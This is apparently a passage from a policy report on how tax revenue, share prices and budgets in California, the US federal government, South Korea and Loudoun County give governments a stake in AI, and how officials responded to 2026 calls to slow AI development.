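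The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, fell 5.9% on the following Monday, its largest daily fall since 1 July. *特朗普抨击Anthropic CEO，称AI发展不能“踩刹车* (罗, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell only 0.48%. Nvidia lost 3.4%, and Corning, which makes optical fibre for data centres, lost more than 13%. The software companies ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday gained between 4% and 7.4%, and the security company CrowdStrike almost 14%.

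Other news could have lowered share prices that day. Oil rose above $108 a barrel and the Federal Reserve was due to decide on interest rates that week, according to Bloomberg's *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers* (2026). But higher interest rates would normally hurt software companies too. Their gains suggest that investors were responding at least partly to the call, perhaps because slower progress would give existing software more time before AI replaces it. Concern about AI-assisted hacking, one of the reasons for Amodei's proposal, may have helped the security companies.

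Most of the fall in chip shares came before Amodei's call. *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact* (Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama, 2026) reported on 13 September that an index of American chip shares had already lost 14% since June, as investors worried that AI companies would not earn enough to justify their spending. Borrowing was also becoming more expensive, just as the largest technology companies were running out of spare cash to pay for data centres. The interest rate on ten-year US government debt had recently passed 5% for the first time since 2007. By the following week, the chip index was 19% below its June peak.

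A much larger fall followed the congressional elections. On 5 November the S&P 500 lost 4.4% and the chip index about 12.2%, according to MarketPulse's *Wall street under pressure*, after several opponents of data-centre expansion won office. Business Today's *Wall Street bleeds* reports that the governor-elect of Texas had promised to stop approving data centres until the state passed protections, and that Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium. Texas has 27% of the country's planned data-centre capacity. Investors also worried about debt and interest rates, and the chip company Qualcomm had published a disappointing forecast.

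The S&P 500 was worth very roughly $68 trillion in September, so a 4.4% fall would have been about $3 trillion. Even if American households had owned all of it and the loss had lasted, cutting their spending by 2 cents for each dollar lost would have reduced it by about $60 billion, or 0.2% of GDP. A heavily reported fall in share prices can therefore have a modest effect on the economy.

Later losses are even harder to attribute to fear of restraint. On 25 November the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, briefly fell 20% below its record close. The Korea Times' *Nasdaq sinks about 4%* (2026) lists concern about regulation as one cause of the month's losses, along with proposed tariffs on 14 trading partners, expectations of higher interest rates and doubts about the returns on AI spending. Share prices alone cannot show how much each cause contributed.

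### Restraints on training, deployment and construction

Limits on training new models might have little effect on spending at first, because companies could use the same chips to run existing models for customers. Caixin's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026) reports that, after Amodei's call, analysts at the brokerage Bernstein argued that slowing down was not the same as pausing. They added that demand for chips already exceeded supply and came more from running models than from training them. Billy Leung, a strategist quoted by Burgess and colleagues, thought slower progress could even help companies by giving them longer to earn money from what they had built.

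Anthony Saglimbene, a strategist quoted by NDTV, thinks instead that slower development would probably reduce investment. The effect depends on why companies are buying chips. They would keep ordering them if they need them for existing customers, but would order fewer if they are preparing for demand that only better models would create. In either case, share prices are more exposed to a slowdown than current spending is, because some valuations are based on the assumption that models will keep improving quickly.

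Limits on deployment, such as requiring a licence to sell AI agents to banks, would affect the sale and use of existing models. The immediate loss of consumer spending could be small. Knightley cites bank data suggesting that only 2% to 3% of American households pay for AI subscriptions. Lost sales to businesses and foreign customers would probably matter more. The larger risk is to profits, because data-centre owners need customers to use their facilities.

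According to Carpinelli and colleagues, a rack of AI servers costs about $4.5 million to install and $0.2 million a year to operate. Cloud companies charge between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year to rent one, so a rack in constant use would pay for itself in roughly five to eight months. If a limit on deployment halved its use and the rental price stayed the same, it would pay for itself in about 11 to 17 months. The investment would still look profitable, but the calculation does little to show whether the companies renting the racks earn enough from their own customers to keep paying.

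Jared Bernstein put the AI industry's revenue at just under $300 billion and estimated that it would have to reach $2 trillion to $3 trillion, roughly seven to ten times as much, to justify the industry's investment. A rule that froze deployment at its present level would let users keep their current services but could still destroy much of the companies' market value.

Limits on building data centres would affect investment most directly. Suppose data-centre investment equals 2% of GDP and a moratorium halves it. Investment falls by 1% of GDP, but if three-quarters of the spending goes on imports, American output falls by only 0.25%. Krugman therefore expected Taiwan and South Korea to bear most of the loss from lower spending. Furman, Krugman and Bernstein agreed that the main effect on the United States would come through share prices. In Bivens's example of a $10 trillion loss of stock-market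 wealth, household spending falls by more than twice the 0.25% direct loss of output.

If data-centre spending were merely held at its present level, it would stop contributing to growth. The effect on growth would take time, because builders could finish already approved sites, but shares in suppliers of chips, cooling systems and electrical equipment could fall at once.

Companies that already own data centres might gain from a moratorium, because computing capacity would become scarcer. But shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell sharply for a second day on 5 November. Investors may have expected restrictions to limit its expansion, or worried more about its debts than about its competitors.

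## AI money in tax records and public budgets

Rising AI share prices also bring in tax revenue, but much more for some governments than for others. California collects billions of dollars from employees paid partly in shares. The US federal government taxes the same employees but also lets their employers deduct the cost of data-centre equipment from taxable profit. Federal corporate tax receipts have fallen during the boom. Loudoun County in Virginia taxes the equipment and gets more than a third of its general revenue from data centres.

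### Shares as pay in California

Technology companies often pay employees partly in restricted stock units, which are promises to hand over shares in instalments, often every month or quarter. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislature on the budget, says the state taxes these shares as ordinary income, at their market price on the day the employee receives them. The employer typically sells some of the shares and sends the proceeds to the tax authorities, a practice called stock-pay withholding.

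Suppose an engineer receives 1,000 shares when the price is $200. The shares count as $200,000 of income, and at a withholding rate of 10% the state gets $20,000 at once. If the price were $150, the state would get $15,000. A fall in share prices can therefore reduce state revenue within weeks, even if no company cuts jobs or salaries.

Capital gains tax comes later, when the owner sells. If the engineer sells the shares at $260, the gain is $60 a share, and California taxes it at the same rates as wages. Other investors also pay this tax when they sell.

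Stock pay at California technology companies supplied 13% of the state's income tax withholding in 2026, up from around 5% in 2021, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic IPO delivers US$1 billion income tax boost to California* (2026). In December 2025, the Legislative Analyst's Office put the share at about 10%, or roughly $10 billion a year, which implies total withholding of about $100 billion. The office's *California Economy and Taxes* (2026) gives a growth trend of 8% for the year to October. If withholding grew at that rate, 13% of it would now be about $14 billion. The state plans to spend about $250 billion this year from its General Fund, which pays for most public services, so tax withheld from technology stock pay would cover 5% to 6% of that spending. Tobacco supplies a similar share of revenue in China.

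Not all of this money comes from AI. The estimate is based on companies' financial reports, and an earlier version covered Apple, PayPal, Intuit and Cisco as well as Nvidia and Broadcom (CalMatters, 2026). An Apple employee's shares may rise because of phone sales rather than AI. The office also has to assume how many of each company's employees live in California and how much of the withholding goes to the state.

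The estimate leaves out some of the state's exposure to share prices. Late in 2025, withholding from other kinds of pay was growing by about 8% a year, although employment was flat and total pay was up only about 2%. The Legislative Analyst's Office suspects that the stock market was responsible in ways the office's data can't capture. In the last quarter of 2022, after a large fall in share prices, withholding was nearly $3 billion lower than a year earlier, and stock pay at the large technology companies explained only a small part of the drop.

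Capital gains probably bring in more tax revenue than stock pay does. The California Department of Finance estimated in May 2026 that Californians realised $287 billion in gains in 2025, second only to $349 billion in 2021. At an average tax rate of 10%, the 2025 gains would yield about $29 billion. These gains include profits on property and companies unrelated to AI, so the figure shows how much the state relies on asset prices in general.

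These taxes fall on a small number of people. The richest 1% pay nearly half of California's personal income tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Budget Weak, Despite $11B AI Boom* (2025). Withholding in October 2026 was 15% above the budget estimate, even though the number of employed Californians had fallen by about 290,000 since January. The budget can thus depend on AI while most of the state's workers benefit little from the boom.

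### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 brought California $1 billion in income tax, Bloomberg reported. That equaled half the deficit the state expected for the fiscal year starting in July 2027, but less than 0.5% of its $352 billion annual budget, which includes money outside the General Fund. The listing also brought New York City $60 million.

A company's market value is a poor guide to how much tax its listing will produce. Meta, then called Facebook, was worth roughly $104 billion when it listed in 2012, and California collected about $1.3 billion in tax from the listing, according to RTTNews' *California Poised for Tax Windfall From SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs*. Anthropic's listing produced less tax, although people had expected the company to be worth up to about $1 trillion. Analysts had warned that newer pay structures and tax strategies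 might reduce the immediate revenue. At SpaceX, for example, many employees had paid tax on their shares before the company listed.

A listing is also a one-off event, so the larger risk is to the taxes on stock pay and capital gains that the state now collects every year. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy & Taxes Blog* (2026) records $1.5 billion of withholding on 19 March 2026, the most in a single day. Broadcom's share payouts probably raised receipts that month.

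### What a market crash would cost California

In November 2026, California's Legislative Analyst's Office forecast a deficit of $2 billion for the 2027–28 fiscal year, rising to about $15 billion the next year and almost $20 billion by 2030–31. If the stock market peaked at the end of 2026 and crashed during 2027, the deficit would instead be about $35 billion a year from 2028–29 through 2030–31, according to Riquelmy in *California advised to watch for stock market bust when budgeting*.

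The crash would therefore account for roughly $15 billion to $20 billion of the annual shortfall. The rest would exist without a crash, because the state has committed to more spending than its taxes can support. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *State Budget Condition* (2026) reports that General Fund spending grew from $146 billion in 2019–20 to a proposed $248 billion for 2026–27, and describes the AI revenue as "masking—but not resolving" the underlying shortfall. Some of the spending growth began during the surpluses after the pandemic, before the AI boom.

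A crash could be worse than the scenario. Past major stock market falls have cut California's income tax revenue by 30% for three years. In May, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) warned that a repeat of the dot-com crash, when internet shares collapsed after 2000, could cause a revenue shortfall of $100 billion. The state's minimum contribution to schools usually falls when revenue does, so the state would not have to cover the whole shortfall by cutting other services.

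The warnings from the Legislative Analyst's Office have so far been early. In November 2025 the office thought the market was overheated and forecast an $18 billion deficit for the following year, partly because it allowed for a downturn. The governor's January budget put the gap at about $3 billion, mainly because it did not allow for that risk, according to the office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026). Revenue then grew strongly, and in November 2026 the office expected $11 billion more than the state had assumed in June. The governor's forecast was the better guide to that year's revenue, though the office argues that the longer boom has made a sharp fall more likely.

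The crash scenario describes a collapse in share prices from any cause, so it is not an estimate of what regulating AI would cost. Most safety rules would have a much smaller effect, and the office found that smaller, short-lived market falls usually do little lasting damage to revenue. A restraint that lowered technology shares by 5% for a month would hardly affect California's budget, but one that convinced investors the industry would never earn the profits they expected could cause such a collapse.

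California would have trouble replacing AI-related tax revenue. Closing even a $15 billion gap would require service cuts on the scale of every voluntary expansion since 2019, excluding increases in education funding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State analyst warns of devastating budget deficits in California* (2026). The state has already borrowed nearly $30 billion to cover earlier gaps. It could also struggle to adjust in time. Markets fall within hours or days, while the state plans its budget about 18 months ahead, according to Ann Hollingshead of the Legislative Analyst's Office in Jefferson Public Radio's *California's budget outlook has improved, but state remains vulnerable to market downturn* (2026).

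In November 2026 voters made lost tax revenue even harder to replace. They rejected a one-time tax on billionaires' assets and narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bars new taxes on personal assets such as business interests and retirement accounts. The Los Angeles Times' *Voters pass Proposition 42, barring new taxes on personal assets* (2026) reports that a group funded by technology executives, including Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, put the measure on the ballot. Voters also made the existing high tax rates on top earners permanent, which protects a large source of revenue but also the one that depends most on the stock market. In the rule for when a government restrains an industry, these votes increase c, the cost of replacing each lost dollar.

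### Why federal corporate tax receipts fell

US federal corporate tax receipts fell from about $530 billion in fiscal year 2024 to about $452 billion in 2025, even though the largest technology companies were earning record profits. One reason was a tax law passed in July 2025 that lets companies deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the year they start using it. Under the previous rules, they could have deducted only 40% at once in 2025 and the rest over several years. Servers and cooling systems generally qualify for the full deduction, but the buildings that house them usually do not.

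An immediate deduction delays tax but does not cancel it. Suppose a company makes $100 million a year before deducting equipment costs and spends $50 million on servers in the first year. The federal tax rate is 21%. For simplicity, the alternative in the table spreads the deduction evenly over five years.

| Year | Tax if the deduction is spread over five years | Tax if the company deducts everything at once |
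|---|---|---|
| 1 | $18.9 million | $10.5 million |
| 2 to 5, each year | $18.9 million | $21 million |
| Five-year total | $94.5 million | $94.5 million |

The government collects the same total tax, but some of it later. If the company buys more equipment each year, however, new deductions keep postponing the tax. Suppose its purchases rise from $10 million to $50 million over five years, in steps of $10 million. In the fifth year it can deduct $50 million if it deducts purchases immediately, but only $30 million if it spreads each one over five years. Immediate deduction therefore lowers its tax that year by $4.2 million.

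A moratorium on data centres could thus increase federal corporate tax receipts at first. If the company stopped buying servers in the sixth year, it would have nothing to deduct under the immediate rule, and all its profit would be taxable. But if share prices collapsed and customers cancelled their orders, the government could lose more tax from falling profits than it gained from the smaller deductions.

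Research spending also reduced receipts. From 2022, companies had to spread the deduction for research in the United States over five years. The 2025 law let them deduct new domestic research immediately and quickly claim the remaining deductions from earlier years, which temporarily lowered their taxes. Meta told investors in October 2025 that it expected the law to reduce its federal tax payments significantly.

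Factors other than investment caused part of the fall. In 2023 the government let taxpayers in disaster areas, including most of California, postpone payments until after the fiscal year ended, which moved revenue into fiscal year 2024 and made 2025 look worse by comparison. Tariffs also raised many companies' costs in 2025. Oil companies and car makers can also claim the deductions, so the $78 billion fall does not measure what the AI boom cost the Treasury.

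The federal government also gains from AI through individual income tax. If California's $14 billion of withholding on stock pay is about 10% of the shares' value, employees received about $140 billion in shares. Federal withholding on such pay is 22%, or 37% on amounts above $1 million a year, so the federal government would collect between $31 billion and $52 billion. This is at most about 1% of its $5.2 trillion in revenue in 2025, so the shares matter several times as much to California's budget as to the federal one.

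Federal capital gains revenue is harder to track because monthly accounts combine it with other individual income tax, and detailed statistics from tax returns appear about two years later. The top rate is 23.8%, including a surcharge on investment income. Capital gains have supplied roughly a tenth of individual income tax in ordinary years, and more in booms. Individual income tax brings in about half of federal revenue, so halving an ordinary year's gains would reduce total federal revenue by about 2.5%. The federal government can also borrow to cover a gap, whereas California's constitution requires its legislature to pass a balanced budget.

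### Chip profits in South Korea

An American company can deduct the cost of a server, but part of that cost is taxable profit for its suppliers. Nvidia pays some of the tax on that profit in the United States. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, which make much of the memory in AI servers, pay a large part of theirs in South Korea.

That revenue can disappear quickly. South Korea collected 103.6 trillion won in corporate tax in 2022, about 26% of national tax revenue. Memory chip prices then collapsed, and Samsung made an operating loss in its Korean accounts for 2023, so it paid no corporate tax on that year's results. By 2024 corporate tax revenue had fallen to 62.5 trillion won, about 19% of tax revenue, though other exporters had also had a bad year. Demand for AI memory helped raise it to about 85 trillion won in 2025.

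In spring 2026 South Korea funded an extra budget of about 26 trillion won mostly with unexpected tax revenue, largely from chip profits and a booming stock market. If any of that money went into permanent programmes, the next fall in memory chip prices will leave a gap in their funding.

South Korea's revenue also depends on decisions it does not control. A moratorium on American data centres would reduce orders for Korean chips, much as a federal anti-smoking measure can reduce an American state's tobacco settlement money. South Korea could lobby against the moratorium, but its financial stake would not directly weaken the American government's willingness to restrain AI.

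### Loudoun County's data centres

Loudoun County, near Washington, has the world's largest concentration of data centres. They supplied nearly 40% of its general revenue in the mid-2020s, mainly through a yearly tax on computer equipment. The revenue has helped the county cut homeowners' property tax rate by about a third since 2012. Losing the data centres would mean a large tax rise or deep cuts to schools, which take most of the county's local tax money.

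Revenue from a tax on servers depends on continued purchases because computers lose value quickly. Suppose a county values a server at 50% of its cost in the first year, 40% in the second, and so on down to 10% in the fifth, after which the owner scraps it. A company that buys $100 million of servers every year owns servers with a taxable value of $150 million. At a tax rate of 4%, the county collects $6 million a year. If the company stops buying, the county collects $4 million the next year and $2.4 million the year after that.

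Under a ban on new data centres, the county would instead lose growth in revenue but keep most of what it already had, because existing centres could keep replacing their servers. In March 2025, after residents complained about noise, power lines and the loss of land, Loudoun ended the automatic approval of data centres in areas where its zoning had allowed them. Each new project now needs a vote by the county's elected supervisors. The county was willing to restrict an industry that supplied a large part of its budget, but the restriction it chose left its existing income mostly intact.

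Virginia's state government has a different stake because it exempts qualifying data centres from sales tax on their equipment. The exemption cost state and local governments $928 million in fiscal year 2023, according to the legislature's audit commission. The state gave up most of that revenue, while counties such as Loudoun kept their property tax. A state with such an exemption has less tax to lose if it restrains data centres, but the exemption shows how much its legislators value the investment. More than 30 states offer something similar, and each may fear that companies will build elsewhere if it stops. Lindblom similarly argued that governments have to induce companies to invest.

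### Intel shares and Nvidia's sales to China

A government can also own shares in the companies. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 433.3 million shares in the chip maker Intel, or 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion. The money was already due to Intel from grants under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and a related defence programme. The act does not expressly allow the government to take shares in return for grants, and critics questioned whether the deal was legal under it. The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It can also buy another 5% at $20 a share, but only if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories.

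Each $10 rise in Intel's share price adds about $4.3 billion to the value of the government's shares. But the government cannot spend that gain until it sells, and Intel suspended its dividend in 2024, so the shares paid no regular income when the government acquired them. Intel is also a weaker measure of the government's stake in AI than Nvidia would be, since much of Intel's business is processors for ordinary computers. The shares mainly give officials a visible investment whose losses would embarrass them.

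In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China in return for export licences. The agreement's legal basis was doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications.

In January 2026 the US government imposed a 25% import tariff on certain advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, with exemptions for chips meant for American data centres. It used a 1962 law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. H200s bound for China travel from Taiwan to the United States for testing, so the government can charge the tariff when they arrive. In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that it had not yet earned revenue from H200 sales to China, so the tariff on those sales had raised little or nothing by then.

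Even $10 billion of such sales would bring in only $2.5 billion, or about 0.05% of federal revenue. But the arrangement creates an unusually direct conflict of interest, because the government receives this money only when it permits sales it had previously blocked for security reasons. A tax on all chip company profits would give it a much weaker reason to approve any particular sale.

### Rules for saving a windfall

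California's main protection against a crash is its rainy day fund, a reserve for budget emergencies. Voters created it in 2004 after the dot-com crash, but legislators emptied it early in the recession that began in 2007, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California has more revenue than expected thanks to AI* (2026). In 2014 voters approved stricter rules on saving and withdrawals. Proposition 2 strengthens those rules. CalMatters' *Prop. 2* (2026) reports that the measure was winning about 60% of the vote on 4 November 2026.

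The measure requires deposits until the fund reaches 20% of General Fund taxes, up from 10%. *Proposition 2* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026) explains that deposits will now count towards the state's constitutional spending limit only when the state withdraws the money. Under the old rule, saving money in a boom could push the state over that limit.

California sets aside 1.5% of General Fund tax revenue every year, plus an extra amount when capital gains taxes are unusually high. California Budget & Policy Center's *Should Voters Approve Proposition 2?* describes the new formula. Suppose General Fund taxes come to $250 billion, including $30 billion from capital gains. The first $20 billion from capital gains, equal to 8% of General Fund taxes, triggers no extra saving. The state sets aside the next $5 billion in full and 1.5 times the remaining $5 billion, for a total of $12.5 billion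 in extra saving. Under the old rule, it would have set aside $10 billion. Schools receive their share first, then half of the rest goes into the reserve fund and half towards state debts.

The rule works automatically, which makes it harder for legislators to spend the revenue from a boom as it arrives. CalMatters' *Becerra faces a $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* reports that the state must save $9 billion under Proposition 2 this year and give schools about $4 billion of the $11 billion in unexpected revenue. Together, these requirements exceed the windfall. A politician who wanted to protect the AI boom to pay for a new programme would therefore gain less than the headline revenue suggests.

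But the reserve is small relative to the possible losses. Before the vote, the state had about $20 billion available for any programme. Even with another $9 billion, it could cover less than a third of the shortfall from three years of $35 billion annual deficits. GrowSF's *14 State Ballot Measures* (2026), a guide from an advocacy group, reports that the Legislative Analyst's Office expects the new rules to cover about half of future shortfalls, up from a third under the old ones. The office had recommended a cap of 50% of General Fund taxes. The fund may also take years to reach its new limit, and a crash in 2027 would come long before then.

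A reserve can also encourage governments to spend more. David Crane, who advised former governor Arnold Schwarzenegger on the economy, argues that governors will commit to programmes based on optimistic forecasts because they know they can use the fund if revenue falls short. The rules limit this by letting the state withdraw money only in an emergency, and no more than half of the fund in the first year. But an emergency includes having too little revenue to maintain an earlier year's spending, so higher spending in a boom can make a later withdrawal easier to justify.

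California still spends most of its stock market revenue as it arrives, unlike Norway, which puts all its net petroleum income into a fund. In January 2026, South Korea announced plans for a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, starting with about 20 trillion won. The fund would make the budget less dependent on chips only if the government deposited windfall revenue before spending it and invested it mostly outside the chip industry. If the fund held shares in Samsung and SK hynix, a fall in memory chip prices would reduce both the government's tax revenue and its savings.

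## Official statements and laws as evidence of a stake in AI

Tax records and growth figures show what a government would lose by restraining AI, but not whether officials consider that loss. If officials do consider it, we would expect some of them to mention growth or revenue when they argue against restraint. We would also expect governments with more to lose to restrain the industry less, and officials to become more protective of it when its share prices fall, as China's leaders did in March 2022.

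### The growth argument in Washington

In November 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made an economic case against restraint, writing that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession. "We can't afford to go backwards," he added, as Asianet Newsable reported. Some readers thought he was preparing the ground for a government rescue of AI companies, but he replied the next day that he opposed any bailout.

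That post was about investment and did not mention any particular rule. Sacks went further near the end of his time in the job. According to a Wall Street Journal account cited by Bove, he told a meeting of technology leaders and lawmakers that he opposed efforts to slow AI because of "all the damage that would do to our economic growth". This is better evidence than the post because an official was arguing against restraint itself to lawmakers who could vote on it.

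His best-known remark came in May 2026, after he had left the job in March. He wrote that stopping progress in AI "would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy", and that growth was popular even if AI was not. Because he was no longer in office, the remark cannot be taken as the government's reason for anything, but it matches what he had said while he was.

In February 2026, Pierre Yared, the acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told a conference of business economists that the administration wanted the United States to dominate AI internationally and did not want "government overregulation" to prevent the build-out (Niquette and Shirley, 2026). He was also asked about a Citrini Research paper that had just unsettled the stock market. In the paper's scenario, AI destroys so many jobs by 2028 that consumer spending and share prices collapse. Yared called this science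 fiction, arguing that an AI productive enough to replace that many workers would also raise incomes.

Growth, rivalry with other countries, dislike of regulation and doubt about the hazard all appear in those few remarks, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. The hazard Yared doubted was economic, and an economist can reject the Citrini scenario without having any view on whether AI might help someone build a weapon or escape its developers' control.

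Other officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, compared the surge in AI investment to the internet boom of the 1990s. Such praise shows that they valued the growth, but not that they would reject a safety rule to protect that growth.

### Replies to the September slowdown calls

Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, and several governments had to respond within a few days, which makes their reasons easier to compare.

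Trump responded the next day from his golf resort in Ireland. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He also said that the things critics were raising would not happen. NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'* reports that he claimed in a later post that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies, and that China would gain most from an American slowdown.

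Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, accepted that AI needed some guardrails but gave the same reason for caution, warning that China "will overlap us" if the government regulates AI development (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium, saying the country would lose its edge to China, with serious consequences for national security (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

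The Chinese government also rejected the call. Its foreign ministry said AI affected the well-being of all humanity and that countries should develop it openly. The ministry blamed "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" for disrupting work on global rules.

British ministers were more sympathetic. LBC's *Angela Rayner ‘pleased’ AI companies talking about threats* reports that Rayner, the housing secretary, was pleased that the companies were discussing threats as well as opportunities. LBC's *UK will ‘heed the warnings’ about AI risks* reports that Louise Haigh, in effect the deputy prime minister, planned to tell trade unionists that ministers must heed the warnings of the people building AI. She also expected AI to improve public services and strengthen businesses. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, wanted to avoid both complacency and hyperbole.

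| Reply | Rivalry with China as a reason not to slow down | Growth, revenue or share prices as a reason | Main other point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, in Ireland | Yes | No | Critics are raising things that won't happen |
| Trump, online | Yes | No | Existing powers are enough |
| Johnson, 13 September | Yes | No | AI needs some guardrails |
| Johnson, 15 September | Yes | No | Companies can regulate themselves |
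| Chinese foreign ministry | No | No | Fear disrupts global rules |
| Rayner | No | No | Britain has a body that studies AI security |
| Haigh | No | No | Ministers must heed the warnings |
| Reynolds | No | No | Most frontier AI comes from the US and China |

Four of these eight replies cite rivalry with China as a reason not to slow down, and none cites growth. Haigh mentioned stronger businesses, but as a benefit of AI, not an objection to restraint. The count depends on what reporters chose to quote, and the two reasons overlap, since the winner of an AI race would presumably collect much of the profit. Politicians may also prefer to talk about national security when they are really worried about share prices. Still, neither Trump nor Johnson is quoted using the growth argument, although Sacks had been making it for almost a year.

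Sacks himself, by then co-chairman of a White House advisory council on science and technology, did not use it in his widely reported reply either. He told the AI leaders that they could agree not to build superintelligence if they did not want to. Johnson said companies should slow down if they wanted to. Vice President JD Vance told them to stop if they were building Frankenstein, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*.

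These answers fit poorly with the idea that the government is protecting growth. A voluntary slowdown would reduce investment, lower share prices and help China as much as a compulsory one of the same size. Officials who object only to the compulsory version seem to care about who decides, although they may have doubted that the companies would ever slow down voluntarily.

### Britain's hopes for growth

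The British replies are harder to reconcile with growth dependence, because AI is central to the government's economic plans. A former government adviser said of the growth strategy, "There is no plan B," according to a BBC analysis carried by MyJoyOnline.

But Britain had less to lose than that implies. Most companies developing the most advanced models are American or Chinese, so a slowdown would have reduced their spending and share prices first. Britain also expected much of its gain from AI to come from future growth. Ministers therefore risked little by saying they would listen.

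They were more cautious about specific powers. That September the government rejected a proposal for an emergency power to switch off AI models that were acting on their own. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the government said that blocking access in Britain would not stop anyone from developing or misusing the models elsewhere. This objection is practical, not financial, and probably sound for a country that hosts few of the developers.

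Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told a parliamentary committee on 23 September that the government was considering the full range of possible interventions (Narayan, 2026). A week later he complained of too much "doomerism" about AI in Westminster (Politics Home, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*, 2026). He called public safety non-negotiable in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), and promised to legislate "wherever necessary", which does not commit the government to any particular limit.

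The autumn Budget created a small fiscal stake in AI. According to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*, it announced a laboratory that would use AI to prepare for pandemics, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies may pay for up to two-thirds of a public safety programme. The sums are tiny next to the national budget, and the same Budget gave £120 million to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

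The government's language became stronger later in the autumn. Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI* reports that on 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said humans must always keep control of AI systems and promised to make this a priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He spoke after share prices fell sharply and a cyberattack, apparently aided by AI, forced a government ministry offline.

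### California's safety laws

California has one of the largest known fiscal stakes in AI, mainly because it taxes the stock-based pay of technology workers. It was nevertheless the first American state to pass a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping to kill more than 50 people. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who raise concerns about such risks. The fine is at most $1 million per violation. The law does not require models to be licensed or let the state block them, so it leaves a company that publishes and follows its plans free to train and sell any model.

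Compliance costs on that scale would hardly affect share prices. A state that cared only about tax revenue could have enacted SB 53, so the law is weak evidence that dependence does not matter.

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have been a harder test because it could have delayed a profitable product. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to undergo yearly independent audits, and it would have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm. The attorney general could have sued companies that broke these rules.

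Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He then objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, not on how people used them, and might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. He did not mention tax revenue. Earlier that month he had worried in public about a chilling effect on the industry, so he gave some weight to its success. But a governor could want to keep a leading industry for its jobs and prestige even if it paid no tax.

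The state's decisions on chatbots for children show the same preference for light duties. In October 2025 Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. He vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering such chatbots to children if they could foreseeably encourage self-harm, because he thought it might amount to a complete ban for minors. Children's use of these chatbots has almost no effect on California's income tax revenue, so a concern for revenue isn't needed to explain why he also preferred procedures to prohibitions for advanced models.

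Worries about revenue are more likely to appear in budget documents, and the Legislative Analyst's Office has written at length about the state's exposure to AI shares. It recommended that the state save more of the resulting revenue. The legislature's estimates of a bill's cost usually include administration and enforcement, but not the income tax lost if share prices fall. An official who opposed a safety bill because of that potential loss would have to say so elsewhere or in private.

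### Federal resistance

The federal government has resisted AI regulation much more than California has, though its budget depends less on the industry. President Trump revoked President Biden's AI safety policy in January 2025. In December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered onerous.

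In between, he signed the tax law that helped reduce corporate tax receipts in 2025. A government trying to maximise its revenue from AI would be unlikely to have put off collecting so much of it. Federal policy makes more sense if officials care about losing output and share value than if they care about tax revenue.

A comparison of two governments cannot establish that. California has a Democratic governor and the federal government had a Republican president, and their parties disagree about regulation in general. The federal government is also responsible for relations with China.

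### Data centres and the 2026 elections

Restrictions on data centres spread quickly in 2026, even though governments that depend on the industry should be especially reluctant to adopt them, because they reduce investment directly. New York's governor paused permits for very large new sites in July, according to Freedom Bunker's *Democrats Spent Year Demanding Data Center Moratoriums* (2026). Mollman's *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (2026) reports that in November voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures on data centres and backed some form of restriction in all but one.

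Texas Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised to continue a pause on data centre approvals, according to Freedom Bunker, a site that opposes such measures. The site also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states where Democrats are likely to restrict data centres have roughly 45% of planned capacity.

A pause of that kind would cost Texas less than its large share of planned capacity suggests. Existing data centres would keep paying property tax, and Texas already exempts qualifying centres from sales tax on their equipment. Texas also has no personal income tax, so a fall in AI share prices would not reduce its revenue as it would California's. A moratorium in Texas could therefore hurt California's budget more than Texas's.

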